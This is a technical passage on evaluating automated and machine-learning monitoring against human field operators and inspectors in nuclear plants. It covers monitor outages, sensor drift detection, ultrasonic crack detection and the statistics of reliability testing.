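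A monitor that is down for 44 hours a year still watches a pump far longer than a field operator does. An operator who looks at the pump for ten seconds every four hours leaves it unwatched for more than 99.9% of the year. But the operator's absences are short and evenly spaced, while the monitor's could come all at once. If a leak becomes serious after 12 hours, an operator on four-hourly rounds has about three chances to find it in time. A monitor that failed just before the leak began and stayed down for 44 hours would miss it until it was already serious. Five-minute interruptions adding up to 44 hours over the year would hardly delay detection.

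The monitor may also be down just when a fault occurs. A power failure, flood or fire can damage a pump and cut off its monitor at the same time. If 10% of the relevant faults came with a loss of power to the monitor, it would be down for more than 10% of them, even with 99.5% availability overall. A backup power supply helps only if it also powers the sensors and the network.

The licensee therefore needs a plan for when the monitor is down. When its heartbeat signal stops, field operators could resume their rounds within a set time, or the crew could shut down the pump. Either plan requires enough trained people on site at 3 a.m., and a proposal to replace them may have left out the cost of keeping them there.

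### A whole shift and a whole year

Both people and the monitor are likely to do better in a short test than in routine operation, but not by the same amount. The people are fresh and expect a fault. The monitor's server is running, its lens is clean, and it often reads its data from a file instead of a live connection that could drop. The table uses invented figures for a fault that someone must detect promptly, so any fault that arises while the monitor is down counts as a miss.

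| | Detected in a short test | Detected over a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew** | 88% | 84% |
| **Monitor, failures noticed at once** | 90% | 89.6% |
| **Monitor, failures found by a weekly test** | 90% | 82.6% |

The last two rows use the same model. With weekly tests, it does better than the crew in the trial but worse in service. The outages would matter much less for a fault that lasts for weeks, such as a worn bearing, because the monitor could still detect the fault after an outage ended.

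To measure the yearly figures, the licensee would have to spread imitation faults across all hours and seasons, including the end of night shifts, shift handovers, weekends and the days after a software update. It should count those that fall during an outage, since a supplier may want to exclude them on the grounds that the model was not responsible.

Such a trial needs many planted faults to compare crews, but operators behave less naturally when faults are frequent. To plant 200 faults in a year, the team would have to plant one about every 44 hours, often enough for operators to expect them. Ten a year would let operators behave more naturally, but would be too few to distinguish a good crew from a poor one. The licensee can reduce the problem by spreading the faults over many crews and areas, so that each operator meets few of them. It would then be measuring the workforce as a whole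 and would learn little about any one crew.

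## Whether finer detail improves detection

The third benefit on Adelard's list for ONR is that automated monitoring can take in more detail than a person can. It can follow more channels at once (a channel is the stream of readings from one sensor) or detect smaller deviations in each. A field operator can compare a handful of gauges and might notice one that reads 5% high, while software can compare hundreds and may pick up a deviation of 0.5%.

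The extra detail is useful only if it contains information about faults. A channel unrelated to the pump adds noise, and a deviation too small to affect the plant requires no action from the crew. Published results on sensor calibration checks and ultrasonic crack detection show where detail helps and where it doesn't.

### Checking sensors against each other

A pressure transmitter turns the pressure in a pipe or vessel into an electrical signal. Plants also use transmitters to work out water level and flow from differences in pressure. The reading can slowly drift from the true value. If it drifts low on a transmitter that should trip the reactor at high pressure, the trip will come late. To correct drift, technicians have traditionally calibrated every safety-related transmitter at each refuelling outage by applying known pressures and adjusting the output.

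NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, which the University of Tennessee prepared in 2006, cites studies in which fewer than 5% of the 50 to 150 channels calibrated needed maintenance. Each calibration cost $900 to $2,000. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, mentions that calibration can also damage a transmitter through pressure surges or trap air in its sensing line. If a transmitter starts to drift a week after its calibration, the drift may go unnoticed until the next outage, perhaps 18 months later.

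On-line monitoring compares the transmitters while the plant is running. The American Nuclear Society's *Online monitoring technology to extend calibration intervals of nuclear plant pressure transmitters* describes a version in which software averages the readings of several transmitters that measure the same quantity and identifies any transmitter whose reading is too far from the average.

A faulty reading pulls a plain average toward itself, an effect engineers call spillover. Suppose three transmitters read 100.0, 100.1 and 101.2 (invented figures), and the third is faulty. Their average is 100.43, so the third appears to be only 0.77 too high, and the two healthy ones appear to be low. An algorithm from EPRI reduces this effect by weighting each reading by the number of others it agrees with. If readings within 0.5 of each other count as agreeing, the first two agree and the third agrees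 with neither. The weighted average is then 100.05, and the third reading is 1.15 above it.

#### Predicting each sensor from the others

Averaging needs several transmitters on the same quantity. A model can also use different quantities that normally change together, such as temperature, flow and reactor power. One well-known technique, the multivariate state estimation technique (MSET), stores snapshots of the plant's readings from a time when every sensor was healthy. When a new snapshot x arrives, the software calculates

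w = (Aᵀ ⊗ A)⁻¹ (Aᵀ ⊗ x)

x̂ = A w

where each column of A is a stored snapshot and ⊗ is an operation that measures how alike two snapshots are. The first line produces a weight for each stored snapshot, favouring those that resemble the new one and correcting for stored snapshots that resemble each other. The second line combines the stored snapshots, using those weights, into an estimate x̂ of what every sensor should read.

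The software then tests whether the gap between a sensor's reading and the model's estimate is larger than noise can explain, for instance with the sequential test. The 2006 review describes two limits for this gap. If the gap passes the smaller limit, technicians calibrate the sensor at the next outage, and if it passes the larger one, the plant has to declare the channel inoperable. Both limits have to be tighter when the model's estimates are less certain. In the review's example of a slowly drifting instrument, the drift reached each limit almost a year earlier with the less certain of two models.

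Adding signals doesn't always improve the estimates. An irrelevant signal makes them more variable, while leaving out a relevant one biases them. Engineers therefore usually build a model from fewer than 30 closely related signals. A reactor with 2,000 signals would need dozens of separate models, so a supplier's claim that its software "watches everything" needs further explanation.

The best reason to use a model instead of an average is that a model could detect shared drift. At the Millstone 3 plant in Connecticut in 1987, oil gradually leaked from the sealed modules of a group of pressure transmitters, and they all drifted in the same direction. An average of those transmitters would drift with them and so would not reveal the fault. A model that also uses other kinds of sensors could detect the mismatch between those sensors and the transmitters. Shared drift is very rare (the review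 identified only this case), but it gives a UK licensee an answer when ONR asks why a simpler method is not enough.

### What the American regulator accepted

In 1998 EPRI sent the NRC a topical report, a document that the regulator reviews once so that many plants can refer to it. EPRI proposed that plants calibrate each transmitter at least once every eight years, instead of once every fuel cycle. At every outage, technicians would still calibrate at least one transmitter in each group, and any others the software had flagged.

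NRC staff objected that the plant rarely operates near its trip limits, so the software would not check a transmitter at the pressure where the check matters most. They also said that the software's estimates were less accurate than the reference pressures technicians use and were not traceable to a national standard, and that technicians would stop examining the instruments regularly. EPRI answered that the NRC should compare the two methods as a whole instead of one function at a time.

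In July 2000 the NRC accepted the general concept of on-line monitoring. Its staff agreed that it was less accurate than calibration but concluded that, overall, it gave greater assurance that instruments were working throughout the cycle. A UK licensee that wants to replace people with automated monitoring may well have to argue similarly that a frequent, rougher check gives more assurance than a precise one every 18 months.

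The approval came with 14 requirements and did not endorse a particular algorithm. A plant had to leave out instruments that always work near one end of their range, unless it could justify including them. It also had to allow for the uncertainty in every estimate and test the software with known inputs before each scheduled use. According to a Department of Energy project abstract, the industry found a few of the requirements too restrictive and expensive, so it did not use the approval to cut back on calibrations. The project's leader works for Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), a company that sells on-line monitoring.

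AMS then wrote its own topical report, which the NRC approved in August 2021, according to the Department of Energy's *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2023). The approved method compares each transmitter with the average of its group and uses no ML. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* limits the method to pressure, level and flow transmitters. Each plant must still apply to change its licence. To guard against shared drift, the plant must also calibrate at least one transmitter per group at a fixed "backstop" interval, which is shorter for groups at greater risk.

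According to the draft evaluation, drift monitoring can identify 31 of the 35 ways in which the transmitters can fail. The other four involve a change in the thickness of the fluid inside a transmitter and blocked holes in one type of transmitter. The NRC noted that routine calibration doesn't test for these either, so switching methods would not make a plant worse at detecting them.

#### Reading the Sizewell B results

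Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, ran on-line monitoring and manual calibration together, which let AMS compare their results.

| Outcome | Share of calibrations |
|---|---|
| **Both methods agreed** | 81.8% |
| **Monitoring flagged a transmitter, but calibration found no significant drift** | 17.7% |
| **Calibration found a problem that monitoring had missed** | about 0.5% |

The 0.5% miss rate is a share of all calibrations, most of which were probably on healthy transmitters, so the software probably missed a higher share of the drifted ones. Suppose that 10% of the transmitters had drifted, roughly the share that needed adjustment in the American data AMS cites. In 1,000 calibrations, the software would have missed 5 drifted transmitters and caught 95 of 100, or 95%. If only 2% had drifted, it would have caught 15 of 20, or 75%. The NRC's summary does not give the number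 that had drifted.

AMS argued that the misses were acceptable because technicians would have made more errors over the same period. This is plausible, since some disagreements in AMS's other comparisons probably came from faulty calibrations. But AMS would need a count of the technicians' errors to prove it, and the NRC's summary doesn't include one.

The false flags matter less here than they would in a control room, because each one only sends technicians to do a check they would have done anyway under the old schedule. On the 10% assumption, technicians would check 272 transmitters (95 that had drifted and 177 that had not) instead of all 1,000.

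Plants have taken up the method slowly. Southern Nuclear proposed it for two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022), and AMS says that the NRC's approval there was the first use of the 2021 report. AMS also reports, in an undated count, that six reactor units have received approval and that more applications have been submitted. Sizewell B had a stronger reason to start early. It has two to three times as many instruments as an average American plant, and averaging works better with more instruments, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience*. A 2006 EPRI report in the NRC's files puts the owner's goal at nearly 2,500 monitored transmitters.

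ML has less of a track record in this job than averaging does. A document in the NRC's files describes a trial in which engineers trained several models on data from a group of level transmitters that were working properly, then tested them all on data from a period when one transmitter drifted. This is a sensible way to compare models, but the document's presence in the NRC's files does not amount to NRC approval.

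### Finding smaller cracks

Ultrasonic inspection depends on the other kind of detail, small differences within a single record. An inspector is more likely to find a large crack than a small one, so specialists describe performance with a curve, POD(a), which gives the probability of detecting a crack of size a. They estimate it by testing inspectors on cracks of known size and recording a hit or a miss for each. A common form of the curve is

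ln[POD ÷ (1 − POD)] = b₀ + b₁ ln(a)

where b₀ and b₁ are numbers fitted to the results. For an invented inspector whose odds of detection rise ninefold each time the crack doubles in size, the curve might give:

| Crack size | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 10% |
| 1 mm | 50% |
| 2 mm | 90% |
| 4 mm | 99% |

This inspector would detect 99% of the cracks in a test of 4 mm cracks and 50% in a test of 1 mm cracks. A single detection rate therefore means little without the crack sizes. The 90% figure for human inspectors in the UK's first sandbox, for example, has no stated flaw size.

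Specialists usually summarise the curve with the crack size at which the probability of detection reaches 90%. Because a test uses a limited number of cracks, they report a cautious version, a90/95, the smallest size at which they can be 95% confident that this probability is at least 90%. A lower a90/95 is better.

#### A contest between a network and three inspectors

In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019), Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues compared a neural network with human inspectors on the same images. They scanned a weld in a stainless steel pipe, which is hard to inspect because the steel's grain structure produces a lot of noise. The weld contained three manufactured fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. The researchers separated the cracks' signals from the background, then used software to weaken the signals and implant them elsewhere in the scan. These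 "virtual flaws" simulated many smaller cracks.

They generated 20,000 images this way to train and check the network. In some, they copied a piece of undamaged weld to a new place, so that the network would not learn to recognise the editing instead of the cracks. The final test had 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks. Three experienced inspectors from VTT, a Finnish research centre, examined the same images after a chance to practise on similar ones.

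| | a90/95 | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector 1** | 3.0 mm | 36 |
| **Inspector 2** | 2.7 mm | 917 |
| **Inspector 3** | 5.6 mm | 2 |
| **Network** | 0.9 mm | 0 |

The inspectors differed from each other as much as the best of them differed from the network. Inspector 3 was cautious and missed more small cracks. Inspector 2 marked more than four false cracks per image on average and did only slightly better than Inspector 1, who made 36 false calls in total. A licensee that had tested only one of the three would have had a very different human baseline.

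The network found all 86 cracks, and Virkkunen and colleagues called its performance superhuman. It was on this test, but its 0.9 mm figure should be compared cautiously with the inspectors' figures, because it is the size of the smallest crack the network found, while theirs come from fitted curves. The usual calculation fails when there are no misses, so the researchers added 30 imaginary misses of zero-sized cracks to all the results. The false calls may not be comparable either, because inspectors could mark several places in one image, while the network seems to have given a single answer for each image.

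#### How far virtual flaws can be trusted

All 86 cracked images came from the same three physical cracks. Real cracks vary in shape, roughness and angle, and the American standard for this kind of test calls for 30 cracks, mainly to capture that variation. Virkkunen and colleagues said that three were clearly too few and that they did not expect the network to work on more general tasks in its current form.

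The scaling adds the assumption that a small crack produces the same signal as a large one, only weaker. If real small cracks also differ in the pattern of their echoes, a network could be excellent at finding scaled-down large cracks but poor at finding real small ones. The comparison was fair in that the inspectors saw the same images, but the network had trained on thousands of closely related ones. An inspector's experience covers many other welds, which didn't help in this test but would help in a plant.

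The images also left out information that inspectors would normally have. They came from one scan at one angle, and processing had removed most of the signal's frequency detail. However, 43% of the images contained a crack, which would keep anyone more alert than spending a week inspecting metal without cracks.

Newer work has moved closer to real equipment but has not repeated the 2019 comparison between a model and people. The analysts who took the blind test for EPRI's reactor-lid inspection had the model's help, so their results do not show how the two compare, and neither UK sandbox tested a model against people. The 2019 result is therefore not enough to justify replacing an inspector, but it is a good reason to run a larger trial with at least 30 physical cracks that the developers have never seen.

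#### When a smaller crack matters

Even if the network can detect smaller cracks than human inspectors can, using it may not make the plant safer. Suppose a weld can tolerate a 10 mm crack, cracks grow by 1 mm a year, and the plant inspects the weld every six years (all invented figures). A crack just under 5.6 mm, which Inspector 3 might miss, would reach about 11.6 mm before the next inspection. A crack just under 3.0 mm, which Inspector 1 might miss, would reach about 9.0 mm, so Inspector 1 is good enough for this weld. The network's 0.9 mm detection limit would add margin or let the plant inspect less often, but the network would also find small flaws that never grow. If the plant cut into sound pipework to check them, workers would be exposed to radiation unnecessarily.

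How much a safety case can rely on such results also depends on how important the component is. Operations Engineer magazine reports that participants in the same sandbox thought AI could help to optimise the safety margins of fairly important components if the licensee treated the AI's uncertainty cautiously. For the most important components, ONR considered it difficult to use ML as a primary argument, though ML might show how cautious the existing margins are.

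### The arithmetic of a thousand channels

Every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a monitor tests 1,000 channels once a minute, and each test has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. The monitor runs 1.44 million tests a day and raises about 1.4 false alarms a day, or 43 a month. If one real fault occurs each month and the monitor always catches it, one alert in 44 (about 2%) is real.

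This can happen even though the monitor is far less likely than a person to raise a false alarm on each check. A field operator who reads 100 gauges on six rounds a day makes 600 readings. At the monitor's false alarm rate per check, that operator would raise one false alarm every four and a half years. The monitor makes 2,400 times as many checks, so its rate must be 2,400 times lower than the operator's for the two to raise the same number of false alarms.

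Adding channels lowers the share of alerts that are real unless the new channels reveal new faults. With 2,000 channels and still one fault a month, the share falls to about 1%. With the original 1,000 channels, half of the alerts would be real only if the chance of a false alarm were about one in 43 million per test.

Looking for smaller deviations adds even more false alarms. If the noise follows a bell curve, a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm means a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. Lowering the threshold to 4.0, to catch deviations about a sixth smaller, would raise the number of false alarms from 1.4 a day to about 46. Real sensor noise often has more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the actual number could be higher.

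Slow faults don't need to be tested for every minute. If the software tested each channel's daily average instead, with the same one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per test, the 1,000 channels would together produce a false alarm about once every three years. This would delay detection by up to a day, which hardly matters for a transmitter that drifts over months. If a supplier advertises minute-by-minute monitoring for such a fault, the extra tests would mostly add false alarms.

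### Grouping, ranking and review

When there are still too many alerts, engineers can group them, rank them or have an analyst review them before they reach the crew, but each of these methods can hide a real fault.

Grouping combines alerts that probably share a cause. If a failing power supply disturbs 30 sensors, the crew gets one notice instead of 30. But if one of those sensors is also responding to a real leak, an engineer who closes the notice as "power supply" dismisses the leak too. Grouping also does little to reduce the number of notices from random false alarms on unrelated channels, since 43 such alarms would still produce 43 notices.

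Suppose an engineer has time to investigate only ten of the month's 44 alerts, so the software ranks them by seriousness. If it ranks them by the size of the deviation, a fault in its early stages goes near the bottom, although the licensee bought the monitor to find small deviations early. Ranking by the importance of the equipment avoids this but relies on somebody having judged the importance correctly. The licensee should count a real fault that nobody had time to investigate as a miss, even if the software listed it.

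In the calibration method that the NRC evaluated, an analyst can study the data from a flagged transmitter and conclude that it doesn't need recalibration. The NRC also told plants to set the flagging limit tighter than the tolerance that their safety calculations allow, but not so tight that it flags healthy transmitters unnecessarily. This approach works well for calibration because the analyst has months to decide and can send a technician to check.

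A control room has less time, and the analyst's mistakes affect the performance of the whole system. If the monitor catches 95% of faults and the analyst recognises 80% of those as real, the plant responds to 76%. Alarm fatigue may well reduce the analyst's 80% further when 98% of alerts are false. A supplier's figure of 95% would be accurate but misleading because it leaves out the analyst's review. The licensee should therefore measure detection after that review, with as many alerts as expected in service.

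### What people notice without a sensor

One of the NRC's objections in 2000 was that technicians who no longer calibrated an instrument would not be there to see problems they might otherwise notice, such as a loose fitting, a damp cable or a corroded bracket. Nobody had listed checking for such faults as part of the calibration job, so a comparison of calibration results would not include them.

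An automated monitor can use only the channels it has, however detailed they are. If a camera faces the front of a pump and water runs down the back, a sharper image will not show the leak. A field operator on rounds who hears a hiss will walk round the pump to look. An operator may also smell hot insulation and trace it to a cabinet that has no temperature sensor because no designer expected it to overheat.

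Human senses also have gaps. Ear protection muffles faint changes in a bearing's sound, people get used to a smell after a few minutes, and nobody can feel radiation. A vibration sensor can detect a worn bearing long before anyone could hear it, so a fair comparison has to include faults that only the sensors would reveal as well as those that only people would.

A search of old reports can show how much the senses the monitor lacks matter. Suppose field operators reported 200 problems over several years, and the monitor's sensors could have shown some sign of 170 of them. If the monitor detects 95% of the problems its sensors can show, it would find about 81% of the 200. A better model could raise that to 85% at most, and any further improvement would take more sensors or more visits.

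Some of the gaps are easy to fill with microphones, thermal cameras and moisture detectors, which each replace part of what an operator notices but add channels and false alarms. For the other gaps, the licensee could keep operator rounds but make them less frequent, much as the NRC required plants to keep calibrating one transmitter per group. A weekly round might be enough to find a slow drip behind a pump, but it would be too infrequent for hot insulation, which could catch fire the same night.

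## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A perfect test score does not prove that a monitor never misses a fault. The neural network in the 2019 weld test found all 86 cracks, but a network that misses one crack in 50 on average would still find all 86 about 18% of the time. The licensee therefore has to work out how high the miss rate could be, given the number of faults in the test.

### The rule of three

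If a monitor misses a share p of faults, the chance that it catches n faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This assumes that the trials are independent of each other and representative of the faults the monitor will meet in service. Engineers usually report the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. A monitor with a higher miss rate would have had less than a one in 20 chance of passing.

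By the exact formula, 299 trials without a miss support a claim that the monitor misses no more than 1 fault in 100, and 2,995 support a claim of no more than 1 in 1,000. EPRI's reactor-lid model got a perfect score on its blind test. That result would support a claim that the model misses no more than 14% of flaws if the test had 20 flaws, or no more than 3% if it had 100.

The same rule works for false alarms, with time in place of trials. A month of normal operation without a false alarm supports a claim that the rate is no more than about one every ten days.

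### What one miss does to a claim

One miss in 299 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the licensee would need 473 trials in total, with no second miss.

| Claim (95% confidence) | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misses at most 1 in 10** | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| **Misses at most 1 in 100** | 299 | 473 | 628 |
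| **Misses at most 1 in 1,000** | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The top row applies to the weld radiographs in ONR's second sandbox, where the target was 90% detection at 95% confidence. A model could meet that target by finding 29 out of 29 serious defects, or 45 out of 46.

A good monitor can easily fail a test that allows no misses. One that misses 1 fault in 1,000 on average has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 299 trials. The licensee may therefore prefer a test that allows one miss, but it has to choose the number of trials beforehand. If it instead plans to stop at 299 trials when there are no misses and continue to 473 when there is one, a monitor that misses 1 fault in 100 on average has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

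After a miss, the developers will probably want to retrain the model and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1997 result that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. Even this may not be cautious enough for an ML model. Adelard warned in 2026 that correcting one error in a model affects its behaviour on all inputs and is likely to introduce other errors. The earlier successes are then weak evidence about the retrained model, so the licensee should repeat the whole test with faults that the developers have not seen.

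### What counts as one trial

A worn bearing that produces 1,000 abnormal readings counts as one trial, not 1,000. If the monitor misses the first reading because the wear barely affects the temperature, it will probably miss the second for the same reason.

Replays raise the same problem. Suppose a team makes 300 test cases from 30 recorded faults by adding different noise to each recording ten times. If the noise makes little difference, the test is equivalent to about 30 independent trials, and a perfect score rules out only miss rates above 9.5%, rather than above 1%. The effective number of trials is between 30 and 300, depending on how much the copies differ. Salako and Muhammad note that even a small correlation between test results can significantly affect a cautious reliability estimate.

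### How many faults a comparison with people needs

The trial numbers so far are for an absolute claim. To show that a monitor is at least as good as people, the licensee also has to allow for chance in the people's results. If the crew and the monitor each work on a separate group of faults, the number of faults in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [H(1 − H) + M(1 − M)] ÷ [δ − (H − M)]²

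where H and M are the true detection rates of the people and the monitor, and δ is the non-inferiority margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a monitor whose shortfall equals the margin to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives a monitor that really detects a share M of faults an 80% chance of passing.

If automated and human monitoring both have a true detection rate of 90%, the licensee needs about 565 faults per group to rule out a shortfall of five percentage points in the automated system's rate, and about 3,530 per group to rule out a shortfall of two points. Halving the shortfall to be ruled out quadruples the number of faults needed.

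A monitor slightly worse than humans needs a much larger test, because its shortfall uses up part of the margin. With a five-point margin, a monitor that detects 89% of faults needs about 920 test faults per group, while one that detects 92% needs about 260. A developer that aims for a monitor that is probably better than humans may therefore save more on testing than it spends on improving the model.

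#### Testing both on the same faults

The trial can be much smaller if the crew and the monitor work on the same faults. Some faults are easier than others, and with separate groups one side may get more of the easy ones by luck. In a paired trial, both face the same mix. A fault that both catch or both miss does not favour either, so the uncertainty comes from the faults on which they disagree. If d is the share of such faults and the two detection rates are equal, the formula becomes

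n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d ÷ δ²

If automated and human monitoring each detect 90% of faults and their misses are unrelated, they disagree on 18% of faults. Testing both on the same faults then requires 565 faults in total for the five-point margin, instead of 565 for each. If they tend to miss the same faults and disagree on only 8%, about 250 faults are enough for that margin, and about 1,570 for a two-point margin.

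The more the monitor's misses overlap with the crew's, the less testing the comparison needs, but the less the monitor would add as an extra check. A licensee can assess both effects from the same trial if it reports all four counts (both caught the fault, only the crew did, only the monitor did, neither did) instead of just two detection rates.

A trial needs more faults when people rarely miss them. In the SACADA example, people missed 1.3% of changes on a safety display. With a margin of half a percentage point, and if the monitor's misses were unrelated to people's, a paired trial would need about 8,060 faults.

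#### Why real faults cannot supply the numbers

Suppose a plant has 20 similar pumps, and each develops a relevant fault once every four years (invented figures). The plant gets five faults a year, so collecting 250 paired faults would take 50 years, and collecting 1,570 would take more than 300. By then the plant would have closed, and the developers would have replaced the model many times.

Pooling results from ten similar plants would bring the 50 years down to five. But pumps, sensors and crews differ between plants, so the pooled faults may be less relevant to any one plant. Most licensees will have to use simulated or planted faults for most of their test cases. The few real faults can still expose a serious problem. If a monitor that caught 99% of simulated faults misses two of the first five real ones, the licensee should stop relying on the simulation, even though five faults are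 far too few to measure a detection rate.

### The limit on what testing can show

The best-known account of this limit is by two specialists in software reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. They calculated the chance that it will run for a further time t as

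t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. To give it an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, the sort of reliability aircraft makers have to claim for some critical systems, the observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours without a failure.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The remaining faults caused failures less often, so each took longer to find and fixing it improved the program less.

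A good development process, experience with similar products and mathematical proof all add to the evidence from testing, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that even together they fell well short of showing that a system meets the most extreme requirements. An observer can make a very strong claim after a modest test only if they already believed very strongly that the system was reliable.

The lowest failure probability that can be demonstrated depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replying to people who quoted their earlier paper as proof that nobody can demonstrate a probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They said they had set no such figure. Faster computers had already lowered the limit by making long simulated tests cheap. But the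 longer the simulated test, the more the result depends on how faithful the simulator is and how reliably the software marks each answer right or wrong.

This second doubt matters a great deal for a monitor. The team knows when it added a fault to a simulation, but an engineer has to judge from old plant records whether a bearing was worn on a given day. If the engineer is wrong about 1 record in 100, the licensee can't use the records to show that a monitor misses only 1 fault in 1,000.

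The gap between the required reliability and the evidence for it is far smaller for a task that people do now than for a protection system. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk because surgeons often make mistakes. If field operators miss 2% of leaks, a licensee needs hundreds or thousands of good trials, not billions. A computer can simulate that many leaks overnight, but the licensee has no way to be sure that they resemble real ones.

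### Adding prior belief, cautiously

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have seen the developers' work and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian inference lets them combine this knowledge with the test results. They first write down a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate. After the test, they raise the probabilities of the miss rates that make the observed results likely and lower the others.

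Few engineers can justify a probability for every possible miss rate, though. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the miss rate is no more than 2%". Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that leads to the worst result after the test, and the licensee claims only that result.

#### A worked example

Suppose engineers hold exactly that belief about a pump monitor (the figures are invented) and can't defend any more detailed one. Before any test, the least favourable prior puts a 90% chance on a miss rate of exactly 2%, and a 10% chance on a monitor that misses everything. The chance of missing the next fault is

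0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118, or 11.8%

The monitor then catches 20 faults out of 20. A monitor that misses every fault could not have done this, so the worst case is now a bad monitor that could still have passed. The miss rate that would most weaken the reliability claim is about 6.8%, using a formula from *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

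| Miss rate | Belief before the test | Chance of catching 20 out of 20 | Belief after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 90% | 66.8% | 96.1% |
| **6.8%** | 10% | 24.5% | 3.9% |

Each belief in the last column is the product of the two columns before it, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The chance of missing the next fault is now 0.961 × 0.02 + 0.039 × 0.068, or about 2.2%.

This average is far below 14%, the upper bound that the 20 trials support by themselves. The two are different measures, but most of the gap comes from the engineers' prior belief that the miss rate was 2%. If they had been 90% sure of a 5% miss rate instead, the same trials would have given an average of 5.2%. The test has mostly removed the concern that the monitor is very unreliable, but it has done little to show that the 2% is right.

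Bishop and colleagues show that no number of clean trials can bring the result below the rate in the original statement, here 2%. The engineers could go lower if they also believed that the monitor might be perfect, since every clean trial would strengthen that belief. The belief is reasonable for a very simple program that someone has checked mathematically, but it is hard to defend for an ML model, whose errors Adelard considers effectively impossible to eliminate completely.

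#### When the monitor misses one

A single miss would make the engineers' statement useless. The least favourable prior would assign the 90% to a perfect monitor, which the miss would rule out, and the other 10% to a monitor that misses nearly everything. Salako and Muhammad explain that the assessor can avoid this only with evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect, which amounts to a second statement about low miss rates.

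They also compared how many trials two methods need to support the claim that software has about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. One method uses a complete prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. The other uses only three pieces of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest.

| Failures during the test | Demands needed with the complete prior | Demands needed with the partial prior |
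|---|---|---|
| **0** | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| **1** | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| **2** | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The conservative method reduces testing when engineers can justify a strong belief, as in the pump example, but it can require ten times as many trials when the belief is weak.

#### Where the belief comes from

In its 2021 report for ONR, Adelard suggested basing the prior on information about how the system was developed. Adelard thought this would fit ONR's principles, which allow a licensee without reliability data to review precedents from comparable circumstances. It also praised the method's "absolute conservatism". Salako and Muhammad more carefully describe the conservatism as relative. A prior that gives the worst result for one claim may not do so for another, and the method is only as conservative as the beliefs and statistical model people put into it.

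A developer's track record is one possible reason to believe a reliability claim. If the developer's last n products all met their target, and an observer knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini would estimate the chance that the next one will too as (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, to be 90% sure that a new monitor misses no more than 2% of faults, a licensee would need eight earlier monitors that had all met that target. Showing with 95% confidence that just one of the eight had met it would take 149 trials with no missed faults. The eight would also have to be similar enough to the new monitor to count as evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

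Good development practice is weaker evidence of reliability for ML than for conventional software. Each stage of a conventional project gives engineers a chance to find mistakes from the stage before. Adelard argued in 2026 that this is unlikely to work for an ML model, because nobody can trace how the designers' intentions turn into the model's parameters. Two inputs that look almost the same can also produce very different outputs, so success on one is poor evidence about the other. Some doubt this use of development evidence even for conventional software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a document that omits guidance on predicting reliability from development measurements because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results.

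The calculation is still valid, but an inspector should first ask why the engineers are 90% sure, and then check how much the result changes if they are 90% sure only of a less favorable claim. For most ML monitors today, the engineers' reasons will probably be too weak to reduce the testing much.

### Claiming less for the model

The licensee can also avoid the limit by relying less on the model. The British precedent is Sizewell B, whose main protection system runs on conventional software. The original safety case required the software to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system, which could be shown to be more reliable, backs up the software.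 By the rule of three, the change cut the number of failure-free trials needed from about 30,000 to about 3,000. Extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

A similar approach could work for a pump. Suppose the plant can tolerate missing 1 leak in 200. Showing this for a model alone would take 598 clean trials. But if the model misses no more than 10% of leaks, and a daily visit misses no more than 5% of the leaks the model misses, together they miss no more than 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Showing these two limits takes only 29 clean trials for the model and 59 for the visit. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the licensee can be only about 90% confident that both hold, rather than 95%.

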